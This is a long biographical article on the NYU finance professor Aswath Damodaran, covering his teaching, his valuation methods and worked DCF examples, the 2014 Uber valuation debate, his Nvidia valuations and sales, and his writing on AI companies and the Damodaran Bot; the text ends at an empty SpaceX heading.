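# Aswath Damodaran: His Career in Valuation and How He Came to Write About AI Companies

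## Education and the teaching career at New York University

Aswath Damodaran is a professor of finance at New York University's Stern School of Business, where he has taught since 1986. His subject is valuation, which means estimating what a business or other asset is worth. Outside the university, investors and students know him for his textbooks, the company data he gives away and his blog, Musings on Markets. Journalists have nicknamed him the "Dean of Valuation".

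His degrees are in accounting, management and finance, and reporters ask him whether the companies that build and sell AI can earn enough cash to justify their share prices, not how the technology works. He tends to answer by drawing on the history of earlier technologies. Fortune (2024) reported his view that markets deal with change through bubbles, in which investors become too hopeful about something new and overreach, a correction follows, and some lasting change remains. In 2026 he applied the same reasoning to AI companies in an interview that excessreturnspod summarized in *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*. He expected a correction for the group as a whole and a few large winners, perhaps one company in ten, and thought the eventual winner might be a company nobody recognizes yet.

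### From Madras to New York

NYU Stern's faculty page, *Aswath Damodaran*, lists four degrees: a B.Com. in accounting from Madras University (1977), an M.S. in management from the Indian Institute of Management (1979), and an M.B.A. (1981) and Ph.D. (1985), both in finance, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Elsewhere, the same page lists the first degree as a B.A. and the second as a postgraduate diploma. The second, from the institute's Bangalore campus, is roughly equivalent to an M.B.A., so his UCLA M.B.A. partly repeated it. He told Green (2022), in *RWH005*, an episode of an investing podcast, that he took a second master's degree because American universities required sixteen years of education and he had fifteen.

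Damodaran arrived in Los Angeles in 1979 intending to find a well-paid job. By 1981 Wall Street was hiring, and he was about to accept a position at an investment bank when he ran out of money. He took work as a teaching assistant in accounting, a subject he did not like and still does not. About fifteen minutes into the first class, he told Green, he realized he wanted to teach for the rest of his life. He went to the finance department and asked how to get into the doctoral program. In the interview that Luskin (2024) published as *Bogleheads on Investing with Aswath Damodaran*, he recalled telling a professor there that he saw research as a means to a teaching post. He had also noticed that professors at research universities teach only about three courses a year, a pace he thought would not burn him out.

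Damodaran is the only source for how he began teaching, and his accounts differ on when it happened. On his website, he writes that he was introduced to teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, where he was a visiting lecturer from 1984 to 1986. The accounts are consistent if Berkeley was where he first taught his own courses. He taught about six courses there, including one on central banking, a subject he knew nothing about and had to learn just ahead of his students. He credits that period with making him a generalist. In 1986 he moved to NYU Stern, where he now holds the Kerschner Family Chair in Finance Education.

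### Early research

In the year of his doctorate, Damodaran (1985) studied how information affects share returns in *Economic Events, Information Structure, and the Return-Generating Process*. He started from the premise that returns depend on the events that change a company's value and on how news of those events reaches investors. He used the moments of the returns, which are summary numbers for their average, spread, lopsidedness and so on, to derive simple measures of how often a company releases information and how accurate and biased that information is. An outsider could therefore, in principle, learn something about a company's disclosures just by studying its share price. In *The impact of information structure on stock returns*, Damodaran (1987) argued that the higher moments also contain significant information.

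Researchers already knew that share returns differ by day of the week, and a common explanation was that companies release different kinds of news on different days. Damodaran (1989), in *The Weekend Effect in Information Releases*, examined announcements of earnings and dividends. Friday announcements were much more likely to report declines, and the shares did worse afterwards than would normally be expected. Average returns after Friday reports were negative for companies of every size. Smaller companies' shares also did worse on the next trading day, either because these companies tended to report after the market closed or because their prices adjusted more slowly.

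Schatzberg and Datta (1992), in *The Weekend Effect and Corporate Dividend Announcements*, examined 138,824 dividend announcements by 3,484 companies over twenty-six years and found no support for the idea that the timing of news causes returns to vary through the week. Later researchers still accepted the narrower finding that Friday announcements contain worse news, and some proposed that managers choose Friday because investors are distracted before the weekend.

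### Why he stopped writing papers

Damodaran published in four of the main finance journals and then gave up academic research. He once wrote, "Life is too short to be spent writing for an echo chamber," a line Ritholtz (2023) asked him to explain in a Bloomberg Radio interview (*Transcript*).

In his answer, Damodaran argued that as a field ages, its researchers have to ask smaller and smaller questions to get published, because a paper on a big question always leaves loose ends for a reviewer to object to. He had also found early on that he was not suited to spending six months on an obscure topic, and he wanted the largest audience he could get, which a journal does not offer. Specialization put him off too. He told Green that four Nobel laureates worked in his building and that he could not compete with specialists in their own fields, but that few of them taught across corporate finance,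 valuation and investing as he did.

He conceded to Ritholtz that there was some hypocrisy in this, since he owed his tenure to papers whose subjects he could no longer remember. The concession is fair, because a professor with tenure can stop publishing research without losing the job. But he had taken one real risk before he got tenure, by writing his first book while his career still depended on journal articles. He also thought he had been lucky to work at Stern, which has a large and varied faculty. By teaching a class of 350, he left his colleagues more time for their research. He doubted that the University of Chicago or Stanford would have let him do the same.

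### In the classroom

Damodaran teaches corporate finance to first-year M.B.A. students and valuation to second-year students, along with a valuation course for undergraduates and a class on investment philosophies. In the interview that Luskin published, he told the host, Rick Ferri, that the two M.B.A. courses are one course from two perspectives. In corporate finance, students look at a business from the inside, as managers who can decide whether to borrow, invest or return cash to shareholders. In valuation, they look at it from the outside, taking the managers' decisions as given, and ask what the business is worth and whether they can buy it for less.

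He opens the valuation course by asking which students are natural number crunchers. In the class of 350 that he described to Ritholtz, about 200 raised their hands, many of them former bankers, accountants and scientists. The other 150 or so counted as storytellers. He wants the first group to learn to trust their imagination, because every forecast involves judgment, and the second to learn enough arithmetic to discipline their stories.

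Much of Damodaran's teaching method is thinking aloud. In *Teach Students to Think Through Problems* (Valentine and Richards, 2019), he said that when a student asks a question, he works toward the answer in front of the class so that students can see which step failed if he is wrong. He advises students to spend half an hour on an analytical question before searching for the answer online. His motto is that he would rather be "transparently wrong than opaquely right", and he applies it to his own investments. In *Ritholtz's Masters in Business* (Ritholtz, 2016), he gave the example of Deutsche Bank, whose shares he valued at about 21.5 and was buying at 13.2. He published his reasoning so that anyone could point out where he was wrong.

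Damodaran's lectures are free to anyone. In the 1990s he recorded his classes with a camcorder at the back of the room and made four VHS copies, and toward the end of the decade he began putting the recordings online. NYU sells certificates based on the same material for about $2,000. He told Green that his contract lets him limit his classes to about 58 students, but he teaches around 300 and in exchange insists on giving the recordings away. He told Ritholtz that about 90% of the roughly 50,000 people who start the online course have left by the twenty-sixth and last session. He responded by cutting his 80-minute lectures to ten-minute versions, and found this easier than he would have liked.

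### Awards and a nickname

Berkeley gave him its Earl Cheit Outstanding Teaching Award in 1985. At NYU he won the Stern School's Excellence in Teaching Award in 1988 and the university-wide Distinguished Teaching Award in 1990, becoming the youngest person to receive the latter. Graduating M.B.A. classes have voted him professor of the year nine times, according to NYU Stern, but sources disagree on two of the years. Damodaran lists 1988, 1991, 1992, 1999, 2001, 2007, 2008, 2012 and 2016, while *Aswath Damodaran MBA, Ph.D*, a speaker's biography from the accountants' association AICPA, lists 2009 and 2013 instead of 2012 and 2016. *Business Week* named him one of the top twelve American business school professors in 1994, which he attributes on his website to "bad ranking systems and weak competition". In 2011 its poll of M.B.A. students found him the most popular business school professor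 in the country. Students mention his availability as well as his lectures, and one 2011 graduate told Carter (2012), in *World's Best B-School Professors*, that he often answered emails within minutes.

According to NYU Stern's *Only At Stern* (2024), the media gave Damodaran the title "Dean of Valuation". He told Ritholtz that it came from a CNBC host who, around 2013, tried about five times to pronounce his surname, gave up, and said he would call him Dean, as in dean of valuation, because it was easier to say.

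### Value, price and the arithmetic between them

Price is what buyers are paying for something today. A listed company's share price is public, and it moves with mood and momentum as well as with news about the business. Intrinsic value is what the company is worth given the cash it is likely to produce and the risk that it will not, and it has to be estimated. Damodaran uses "pricing" to mean the common shortcut of judging a company by what people pay for similar ones, much as an estate agent prices a house from recent sales on the street. He keeps pricing separate from valuation because a whole group of similar companies can be overpriced at once. As an investor, he tries to buy when the price is below his estimate of value and sell when it is well above. He told Ritholtz that by 2016 this rule had led him to buy and sell Amazon four times.

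His main tool for estimating value is the discounted cash flow method, or DCF, which accounts for the fact that money received later is worth less than money received today. An investor who can earn 9% a year elsewhere, at similar risk, should pay only about $9.17 million today for $10 million that will arrive in a year, because $9.17 million growing at 9% becomes about $10 million. The analyst forecasts the cash that a business will have left each year after paying its bills and reinvesting, discounts each year's amount to its value today, and adds up the results.

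The 9% in this example is the cost of capital, the yearly return that the company's investors require. To estimate the return shareholders require, Damodaran starts with what they could earn with no risk of default. For this he uses the rate on ten-year US government bonds rather than three-month bills, because shares are also a long-term investment. He then adds the equity risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors demand for holding shares, and he adds more for companies whose shares add more risk to a diversified portfolio. Lenders also require a return, usually a lower one, and the cost of capital is a weighted average of the two.

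Suppose that a company with no debt will produce $10 million in cash next year, and that the amount will grow by 3% a year forever. At a 9% cost of capital, the first year's cash is worth $9.17 million today, the second year's $8.67 million and the third year's $8.19 million. The amounts keep shrinking, because the discount grows faster than the cash does, and so even an endless series has a finite sum. A short formula gives it:

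Value = next year's cash ÷ (cost of capital − growth rate)

The value here is $10 million divided by 0.06, or about $167 million. More than half of it comes from cash that will arrive after the first ten years. If the cost of capital is 10% instead of 9%, the divisor becomes 0.07 and the value drops by a seventh, to about $143 million, though the business hasn't changed. If the market price of the whole company were $150 million, an analyst using 9% would call it cheap and one using 10% would call it expensive.

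Growth matters just as much. The table shows the same company's value, in millions of dollars, when each input rises or falls by one point.

| Yearly growth | 8% cost of capital | 9% cost of capital | 10% cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 167 | 143 | 125 |
| 3% | 200 | 167 | 143 |
| 4% | 250 | 200 | 167 |

The highest figure is twice the lowest, and a reasonable person could defend any of the inputs.

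The table also overstates the benefit of growth because it leaves out the money a company usually has to reinvest to grow faster. If the company in the example raised its growth from 3% to 4% by spending an extra $2 million next year, and proportionately more in later years, its cash next year would fall to $8 million. At a 9% cost of capital, it would then be worth $160 million, less than before. Damodaran told Ritholtz that companies around the world destroy value this way.

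Professional appraisers routinely make choices of this size. Damodaran complained to Ritholtz that firms valuing a small private business may settle on a 12% discount rate and then add six points just because the business is small, a habit he called "extraordinarily sloppy". With the cash flows in the example, raising the rate from 12% to 18% would cut the value from $111 million to $67 million.

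## Textbooks, free data and the Musings on Markets blog

Much of Damodaran's published work since the 1990s is about how to choose the inputs to a discounted cash flow valuation. He sells his books and makes nearly everything else available for free.

### The books

John Wiley & Sons published Damodaran's first book, *Damodaran on Valuation*, in November 1994. It introduced the main valuation models and explained how to pick the right one for a given case. *Investment Valuation* followed in 1995 and extended the same tools to almost anything an investor can own, including real estate and companies in distress. Its fourth edition (2025) runs to 1,136 pages, about twice the length of the first. When Damodaran rewrote *Damodaran on Valuation* for its second edition (2006), he thought it would be a waste to condense *Investment Valuation*, so he gave nine of the eighteen chapters to what he called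 the loose ends of valuation.

*The Dark Side of Valuation* first came out in 2001, just after the dot-com boom, and Pearson published the third edition in April 2018. It deals with companies that are hard to value, such as start-ups, businesses in distress, banks, commodity producers and groups that operate in many industries. The "dark side" is the temptation to drop first principles in such cases and invent new measures. Damodaran keeps the principles and adapts the inputs, though he accepts that some investments have only a price and no value that anyone can estimate.

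Penguin Random House published *The Corporate Life Cycle* on 20 August 2024. Damodaran explained on his blog that companies age as people do, and that much of their bad decision-making comes from refusing to act their age. In an essay for the publisher, he called this idea his "one unifying construct" for explaining business. Analysts can start from decades of accounts when they forecast an old company's results, but for a young company they rely almost entirely on a story about its future.

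### From a story to a value

When he first taught valuation at NYU in 1986, Damodaran barely mentioned stories. In a 2017 post introducing *Narrative and Numbers*, Damodaran admitted that he had no faith in his own early valuations, because he knew how easily he could move the result by changing a number here and there. A story makes that harder, since each number then has to follow from something he believes about the business. Columbia University Press published the book in 2017. Its method has five steps:

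1. Tell a story about the business. The analyst studies the company, its market and its competitors, then sets out what the company will become. Damodaran's rules are to keep the story simple and focused.
2. Test it against history, economics and common sense. Many things are possible, fewer are plausible and fewer still are probable, and a more ambitious story needs more evidence.
3. Turn the story into inputs. The total market multiplied by the company's market share gives revenue. The operating margin is the part of revenue left after running costs. The sales-to-capital ratio is the extra yearly revenue that each reinvested dollar brings in, so a high ratio means cheap growth. The cost of capital reflects the risk.
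4. Compute the value.
5. Show the result to people who think differently, and revise it when the facts change.

Ferrari, one of the book's cases, shows how a company's story limits the numbers in its valuation. In the slides for a talk, *Numbers and Narrative*, Damodaran described the carmaker as an exclusive club that sold only 7,255 cars in 2014. If it stays exclusive, it can keep its unusually high operating margin of 18.2% and needs no new factories, and its very rich customers will keep buying in a recession. But its revenue can grow by only about 4% a year. An analyst who forecasts faster growth has to explain why the cars would still sell for the same prices once they were common.

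### The Uber debate

In June 2014 investors put $1.2 billion into the ride-hailing company Uber, valuing it at $17 billion. Damodaran had just downloaded the app and had not used it. In *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches* (2014), he treated Uber as a car service that would take business from taxis and attract some new customers, while regulators and imitators kept it from dominating.

To estimate the total market, he added taxi revenues in Tokyo, Britain and the United States to his own estimate of $50 billion for the rest of the world, and arrived at $100 billion a year. At 6% growth, that would become about $179 billion in ten years. He gave Uber 10% of it, or $17.9 billion in fares. Uber would keep 20% of the fares, or about $3.6 billion, as revenue. An operating margin of 40% would leave $1.4 billion before tax and about $860 million after tax. With a sales-to-capital ratio of 5, the $419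 million of revenue added in the tenth year would require $84 million of reinvestment, leaving Uber $776 million in cash that year.

After the tenth year, Damodaran assumed the cash would grow by 2.5% a year forever, with a cost of capital of 8%. Dividing the eleventh year's $793 million by 0.055, the difference between those rates, gives a value of about $14.4 billion at the end of year ten. Discounted to 2014 at a cost of capital that started at 12% and fell to 8%, that amount is worth about $5.2 billion. The cash from the first ten years adds roughly $1.4 billion. He then took off 10% for the chance that Uber would fail and be worth nothing, which left $5.9 billion.

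Damodaran also worked out what would justify $17 billion. With his other inputs fixed, the market would have to be about $300 billion or Uber's share at least 20%. Even using the multiples of revenue that investors were paying for other fashionable start-ups, he priced the company at just under $10 billion.

The news site FiveThirtyEight ran a shorter version on 18 June, and objections followed. Om.co's *Predictions are a risky business* (2014) praised Damodaran's logic but recalled that equally good logic had led him to value Google at less than $15 billion ten years earlier. Bill Gurley, a venture investor who had backed Uber early and sat on its board, gave the fullest reply in *How to Miss by a Mile* (2014), which he published on his blog, Above the Crowd, on 11 July.

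Gurley called most of the model "rather straightforward and typical" but disputed two inputs, the size of the total market and Uber's share of it. He argued that a better and cheaper service makes its market bigger, so past taxi revenue was a poor guide to the market's potential size. He recalled that in 1980 consultants had forecast 900,000 American mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was 109 million. His best evidence came from Uber's chief executive, who had said that taxis and limousines in San Francisco took in about $120 million a year around the time the company started, and that Uber alone now took in well over that amount there. These were actual results, but they came from an interested party and from one unusually favorable city.

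From there Gurley estimated that the car-for-hire market would be three to six times Damodaran's figure. He then added people who would give up their cars. A billion cars at $6,000 a year each cost their owners $6 trillion a year, and he assumed that services like Uber could take 2.5% to 12.5% of that. This brought the total market to between $450 billion and $1.3 trillion. In the case he thought more likely, the market was $1.2 trillion and Uber needed only about 20% of it to reach $250 billion in fares. That was 25 times Damodaran's $10 billion, because Gurley's market was twelve times as large and Uber's share of it was twice as large. Gurley did not estimate the company's value.

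Damodaran did that for him in *Possible, Plausible and Probable* (2014), where he wrote that he "absolutely loved" the reply and ran a cautious version of Gurley's story through his own model. The table compares the resulting valuation with his original one and the one he made fifteen months later. All three come from his slides *The Uber Phenomenon*.

| Input | Damodaran, June 2014 | Gurley's story, valued by Damodaran | Damodaran, September 2015 |
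|---|---|---|---|
| Total market | $100 billion | $300 billion | $230 billion |
| Yearly market growth | 6% | 3% | 10.4% |
| Market share | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Uber's cut of fares | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Value of Uber | $5.9 billion | $53.4 billion | $23.4 billion |

The value in the second column is nine times the value in the first. Uber's projected fares after ten years are also nine times as large, at about $161 billion against $17.9 billion, so market size and share explain practically the whole gap. The two inputs are also hard to separate. Gurley expected a dominant share because every new rider and driver shortens waiting times for the others. Damodaran replied that this helps the leading company in New York but does little for it in Miami, so different companies might win different cities.

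Damodaran sorted Gurley's new markets by how likely they were. Taxi customers were probable. Suburban families and people who rented cars were plausible, but they would need a good reason to change their habits, and existing businesses would fight back. Replacing car ownership was only possible, and he valued that chance separately at $2 billion to $3 billion. He conceded that Gurley knew far more about Uber and might have seen evidence that moved some markets from plausible to probable, but he also thought insiders find it hard not to believe the best of a company. Several readers questioned both men's assumption that Uber could keep taking 20% of each fare despite competition.

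In December 2014, *Up, Up and Away* let readers choose their own inputs for Uber. By September 2015, Damodaran had largely accepted Gurley's view of the market. In his new story, Uber was a logistics company in a market that would reach $618 billion in ten years, compared with $403 billion in his earlier version of Gurley's story. The readers had been right too, and he lowered Uber's cut to 15%. He also reduced the operating margin from 40% to 25% because drivers and insurance were becoming more expensive. His estimate of Uber's value still quadrupled, with about 98% of it coming from cash expected after the tenth year. In *How Do You Value A Company Like Uber?* (2015), he described testing each piece of news by its effect on his story.

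Uber's price kept rising. NextInsight put it at $71 billion in its coverage of a talk Damodaran gave in Singapore in May 2017. Ten years after the debate, the technology writer M.G. Siegler cited Damodaran's post as an example of a forecast that had aged badly. By then Uber was very profitable, was in the S&P 500 index of large American companies and had a market price of more than $150 billion.

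Discounted back ten years at the rates in Damodaran's original model, $150 billion is about $54 billion, almost exactly his figure for Gurley's story. The match is partly luck. Uber sold many new shares after 2014, so its owners at that time did not keep all of the gain, and it built a large meal delivery business that neither man had counted. A market price also doesn't prove value. Still, Damodaran's first valuation was much too low, because he had defined the total market by the industry Uber was entering.

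### The January datasets

Damodaran's dataset began in 1993, when he bought figures on about 2,000 American companies on a compact disc, calculated industry averages for his own valuations and shared them with his students. The 2026 edition, which he described in *Data Update 1 for 2026*, covers all 48,156 listed companies in the world for which he could find a share price above zero. The United States has 5,994 of them, which account for 46.8% of the total market value.

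Damodaran sorts companies into 95 industries and reports data on each industry for the United States, Europe, Japan, the emerging markets and other regions, with China and India also shown separately. His datasets include the inputs for a valuation, such as costs of capital, operating margins, tax rates and sales-to-capital ratios, along with the multiples of earnings and revenue that people use for pricing. An analyst who thinks a start-up will reach a 40% margin can check how many industries have margins that high. According to his data page, he updates nearly everything in the first two weeks of January, most recently on 9 January 2026. He used to share figures for individual companies too, but the data services no longer let him.

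Even an average takes some judgment. Damodaran calculates an industry's average price-earnings ratio by dividing the companies' total market price by their total earnings. This counts companies that lose money, which a simple average would drop because they have no meaningful ratio. Suppose an industry has three companies, each with a market price of $100 million. Two earn $10 million and $5 million, and the third loses $5 million. The first two sell for 10 and 20 times earnings, so the simple average is 15. Damodaran divides $300 million by $10 million and reports 30.

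### The equity risk premium

Damodaran's best-known number is the equity risk premium. Most appraisers estimate it by averaging how much more shares have earned than government bonds in the past. In his January 2026 posts, including *Data Update 3 for 2026*, he put that average at 7.03% a year for the past century, with a standard error of 2.05 points, so the true figure could lie anywhere from about 3% to 11%. The historical average also falls in a crash, just when frightened investors are demanding a higher premium.

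Damodaran works backwards from current share prices instead. Suppose all shares together cost $100 and will pay their owners $4 next year, and the payment will grow by 4% a year forever. Buyers at that price can expect a return of 8%, with 4% from the payment and 4% from its growth. If government bonds pay 4%, the premium is 4 points. If the price then falls to $80 and the expected payments stay the same, the expected return rises to 9% and the premium to 5 points.

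His actual calculation allows growth to change over time and counts share buybacks as well as dividends. On 1 January 2026 the S&P 500 stood at 6,845.5, which implied an expected return of 8.41%. Subtracting the 4.18% yield on ten-year US government bonds left a premium of 4.23%. Damodaran recounted in *The Price of Risk* that the premium nearly doubled from 4.2% in about two months in 2008. He has published a new estimate every month since September 2008.

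Business appraisers regularly use Damodaran's free data. *Damodaran posts his first data update for 2024*, an article in their newsletter BVR, described what the data include and called it generous of him to post them. Kentucky's utility regulator has an October 2025 copy of his home page in its case filings.

Other professionals arrive at different premiums. In January, the advisory firm Kroll (2026) recommended 5.0% for the United States, 0.77 points above Damodaran's figure. For a company with $10 million in cash next year and 3% growth, adding that difference to a 9% cost of capital would cut the value from $167 million to about $148 million. Damodaran sees little use in studying historical returns further. In his tests, his current implied premium tracked actual share returns over the next five and ten years better than the historical average did, though no measure predicted the next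 year well.

A retired investor who read that post objected that a premium of 4% or 6% hardly matters if the analyst gets growth right. This is wrong for a stable company, since raising the premium by two points would cut the value in the same example from $167 million to $125 million. The objection is more reasonable for a company like Uber in 2014, when two views of the market gave values that differed by a factor of nine.

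A more serious difficulty is that a premium taken from current prices carries any mistake in those prices into every valuation. At the end of 1999, near the top of the dot-com boom, the premium was only 2.05%, and an analyst who used it would have found many shares that later collapsed reasonably priced. Damodaran accepts this deliberately, because he thinks the valuation of a company should be neutral about the market as a whole. In his view, anyone who considers shares too expensive should argue separately that the premium is too low. In January 2026 the premium was close to its average since 1960, so he was reluctant to speak of a bubble, though he was keeping his own spare cash in short-term government bills.

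### The blog and his reasons for giving it away

Damodaran's blog, Musings on Markets, combines his valuations and his data. A typical post is a long essay with charts, followed by links to the data and a video version. For a valuation, he adds the spreadsheet so that readers can replace his inputs with their own. He now also publishes the posts on Substack, where *Data Update 5 for 2026* has the same text as on the original blog. His YouTube channel had more than 750,000 subscribers in October 2024, according to Metis Strategy's *The Corporate Life Cycle* (2024). He also offered a free twenty-session class on the subject of his life cycle book for people with time but no money.

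Damodaran plays down the generosity of giving his data away. He started the datasets for "purely selfish reasons", because he needed the numbers himself, and he says anyone with time and access to the raw data could produce them. Publishing also brings him corrections. In his Uber slides, he agreed with critics who said he was not a technology person, did not understand the business and had never made money as a venture investor. He invited them to put better numbers into his model.

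Looking back over his work on the January update in 2026, Damodaran concluded that an AI bot would do every part of it better and faster. He plans to involve one in the next update and eventually let it take over almost the entire process.

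## From an Nvidia investment to writing about AI, 2018 to July 2026

Damodaran began studying AI because he owned shares in a company that was profiting from it. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), a blog post of 9 November, he recalled buying the chip designer Nvidia in 2018 for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. He thought it was innovative, had more power over its prices than most chip companies, and was cheap. He paid $29 a share, according to his slides *ChatGPT did this!*

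OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and investors rushed to buy shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. By June 2023 a share cost about $400. To decide whether to sell, Damodaran needed a new estimate of Nvidia's value, which depended on how big the AI chip market would become.

### The 2023 valuation

Damodaran (2023) wrote that a year earlier he would have called AI an incremental change, as he had with cloud computing. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT, which anyone could use, though he didn't think it was the most advanced AI. His students were already asking it valuation questions they would once have brought to him.

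Damodaran put the AI chip market at about $15 billion in 2022, with Nvidia holding roughly 80% of it. Forecasts for 2030 ranged from $200 billion to nearly $300 billion. He assumed that the market would grow as expected and that Nvidia would keep a dominant but smaller share. He also assumed that Nvidia would win 15% of the market for chips in cars, and that its gaming and other businesses would grow by 15% a year. These assumptions put Nvidia's revenue at $267 billion in 2033, about ten times its level at the time.

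This growth would require investment. In 2022 Nvidia had only 65 cents of revenue for every dollar invested in it, counting research as an investment. Damodaran assumed that this would rise to the industry's $1.15. At that ratio, Nvidia would need to invest about $209 billion to add $240 billion of yearly revenue, compared with $369 billion at its 2022 ratio.

With these inputs, the shares were worth about $240, The Irish Times (2023) reported in July, when they were trading at around $420. Any input could be wrong, so Damodaran also ran a simulation, which repeats the valuation many times and draws each input at random from a range.

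| Input | Low end | Main estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2033 | Under $100 billion | $267 billion | Over $600 billion |
| Operating margin, with research counted as investment | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Sales-to-capital ratio | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.94 |
| Cost of capital in the early years | 8.85% | 12.21% | 15% |

A price of $400 was higher than the value in almost 95% of the runs. Damodaran sold half his shares and kept the rest in case Nvidia found another new market. He admitted that this was inconsistent, since he would not have bought the shares at that price, but described himself as a pragmatist rather than a purist.

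### What selling early cost him

On 28 August 2024 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $30 billion. That was an annual rate of $120 billion, already 45% of the revenue Damodaran had forecast for 2033.

Nvidia had split each share into ten that June, so the price of $106 in early September was equivalent to $1,060 for each share he had sold at around $400. An investor who had owned 100 of the old shares, sold half at $400 and kept the rest would have had $73,000 by then, compared with $106,000 from keeping them all. In *The Power of Expectations*, his slides from that month, Damodaran said he was at peace with the decision. He had missed further gains on the half he sold but done very well on the half he kept.

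The forecast had failed much as his first Uber valuation did, because the total market grew faster than he expected. A market growing at a constant rate from $15 billion in 2022 to $250 billion in 2030 would have reached about $30 billion in 2024. In later slides, Damodaran put the actual figure at $80 billion.

He still thought buyers were paying too much. Nvidia's market value had reached about $3 trillion in 2024. Damodaran calculated that to justify that price, sales of AI chips would have to reach about $1 trillion a year, even if Nvidia kept its extraordinary margins and 60% of the market. The highest forecasts for all AI spending were $2 trillion to $3 trillion, so chips would have to account for a third to a half of it.

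In his own story in the later slides, the chip market was $500 billion in 2034, with Nvidia again taking 60%. He assumed infrastructure would cost about 20% of what customers spend on AI, so they would have to spend $2.5 trillion. He also expected Nvidia's margins to shrink. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, would want more of the profit, and Nvidia's four largest customers were rich enough to design their own chips.

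In early February 2025, Barchart's *The Dean of Valuation Says Nvidia Stock Could Plunge by 31%* reported that Damodaran's latest valuation implied a fall of 37%, although the headline gave 31%. He kept selling his shares, and Insider Monkey's undated *Dean of Valuation Aswath Damodaran Says He’d Rather Have His Money* reported that he told CNBC he owned half as many Nvidia shares as a year before and that the company was "richly priced".

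Prior (2026), in *NYU "Dean Of Valuation" Exits Nvidia*, dated the final sale to the end of 2025. Damodaran wrote that he had sold in four installments, the last earlier in 2026, and he is the better source on his own portfolio. Readers often pointed out how much more he could have made by holding the shares. He agreed but said he had no regrets.

### DeepSeek and the cost of AI

Damodaran's Nvidia story depended on AI staying expensive to build. Early in 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek challenged that assumption with a system that performed well using less powerful chips and less data. Investors sold shares in the companies that had gained most from AI.

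According to TheNote's *DeepSeek crashes the AI Party*, a summary of Damodaran's post, he accepted that DeepSeek offered a cheaper way to build AI and could change the story behind these companies. He was less sure what it had really cost to develop, and he raised the political difficulties a Chinese supplier might face. He did not expect DeepSeek to take the whole market.

In the post's title, Damodaran asks whether this was a story break, change or shift, terms he also uses in his teaching. A break, such as a default, ends the story. A change adds or removes a whole market, and a shift alters the size of a market or a company's share and profits within it. For Nvidia, cheaper AI looks most like a shift. If infrastructure made up 10% of AI spending instead of 20%, a $2.5 trillion AI market would produce $250 billion of chip sales, and Nvidia's 60% share would bring in $150 billion instead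 of $300 billion.

That calculation holds AI spending fixed, but lower costs could attract many more users. Barchart took this more hopeful view and suggested that DeepSeek might push Nvidia's shares to new highs. In the example above, AI spending would have to double to $5 trillion to bring chip sales back to where they started.

### The Damodaran Bot

In the spring of 2024 Vasant Dhar, a colleague at Stern who teaches machine learning and data science, called Damodaran to tell him about the Damodaran Bot, an AI system that had processed all of his blog posts and public valuations. Dhar wanted to have it value companies and to compare its work with that of the best students in Damodaran's class.

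The bot, also called DBOT, can value any listed company by following Damodaran's published method, and it writes up the result in his style. According to You On AI's *The DBOT Test*, an online guide, its values came within 50% of market value, which its developers found encouraging. This is a weak test, because any answer from $50 to $150 would pass for a share trading at $100. Market price is also the wrong benchmark, because Damodaran values companies to find mispriced shares, and a perfect copy of him would sometimes produce values far from market prices.

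The guide also quotes the research team's harsher finding that the reports sounded like Damodaran but "failed to capture his analysis and thus lacked credible valuations". Gradient Flow's *Teaching Machines to Value Companies Like a Wall Street Legend* reported that the bot was less curious than human experts and worse at asking questions. Its developers hoped to improve this and to make its reasoning easier to follow.

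In *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, Dhar (2026) described the bot as a tool for long-term investing. When he presented it at a hedge fund, the discussion turned to what would happen if everyone trusted such a bot with their decisions. Dhar wondered whether the AI would then become the market. If every investor traded on the same estimates, prices would move to match them, leaving no gap between price and estimate for someone like Damodaran to exploit.

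Damodaran responded to the bot in *Beat your Bot*, a 2024 post on Musings on Markets. He thought AI most threatened jobs that were mechanical, followed rules and left little to judgment. A valuation for accounting or legal purposes mostly follows rules, so a machine could do it for free and make fewer mistakes. Valuing a company as an investment requires judgments about an uncertain future, which he thought would be harder to automate. He thought bias also made analysts easier to replace, because a machine can copy an analyst whose conclusions are predictable.

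To illustrate the difference, he contrasted chess, which computers had mastered, with driving, where other people behave unpredictably. Driving has since become a weaker example. Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026.

Some of his advice repeated what he already told his students about combining stories with numbers and thinking before searching online. He also recommended learning about many fields and leaving time for the mind to wander. He developed one of his own posts while walking his dog. Damodaran called himself an AI novice who might be misjudging the threat, and said he was old enough that being replaced by a machine would not ruin him financially.

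### Scenarios from doomsday to no effect

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small research firm, published a fictional memo about the economy dated June 2028, written with Alap Shah of Lotus Technology Management. In it, AI agents take over so many white-collar jobs that consumer spending collapses, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026). Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* gives the memo's main figures as 10.2% unemployment, a recession under way since the second quarter of 2027, and a 38% fall in the S&P 500 from its October 2026 peak.

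Share prices fell the next day. In *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, the economist Paul Krugman mentioned reports that the memo was partly responsible, but he did not know whether they were true.

Damodaran replied in March to Citrini's memo and to a report by the financial firm Citadel. In *The AI Disruption*, he considered outcomes ranging from "Doomsday Destruction" to "Do-Nothing Bots". He wrote that most of what the public had heard about AI came from people with something to sell. He sorted the outcomes into the possible, the plausible and the probable, as he had done with Gurley's markets for Uber.

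He advised analysts to attach probabilities to their scenarios. For example, a company might be worth $200 a share if AI transforms its industry, $100 if AI is merely useful and $20 if AI destroys its business. With probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, the shares are worth $96. A reader who finds the worst case less likely can change its probability and see how much the value moves. Marcellus' *The AI Disruption* quoted his explanation that few analysts work this way because they once lacked the data and tools, many are uncomfortable with probabilities, and some fear that admitting uncertainty will look like weakness.

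Economists were doubtful about Citrini's version. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reported a poll in which a panel of them judged the claim that a productivity boom could still hurt the stock market. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Anil Kashyap, an economist at the University of Chicago, objected that the scenario assumes large organizations would change far faster than they plausibly could.

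### Valuing SpaceX before and after its prospectus

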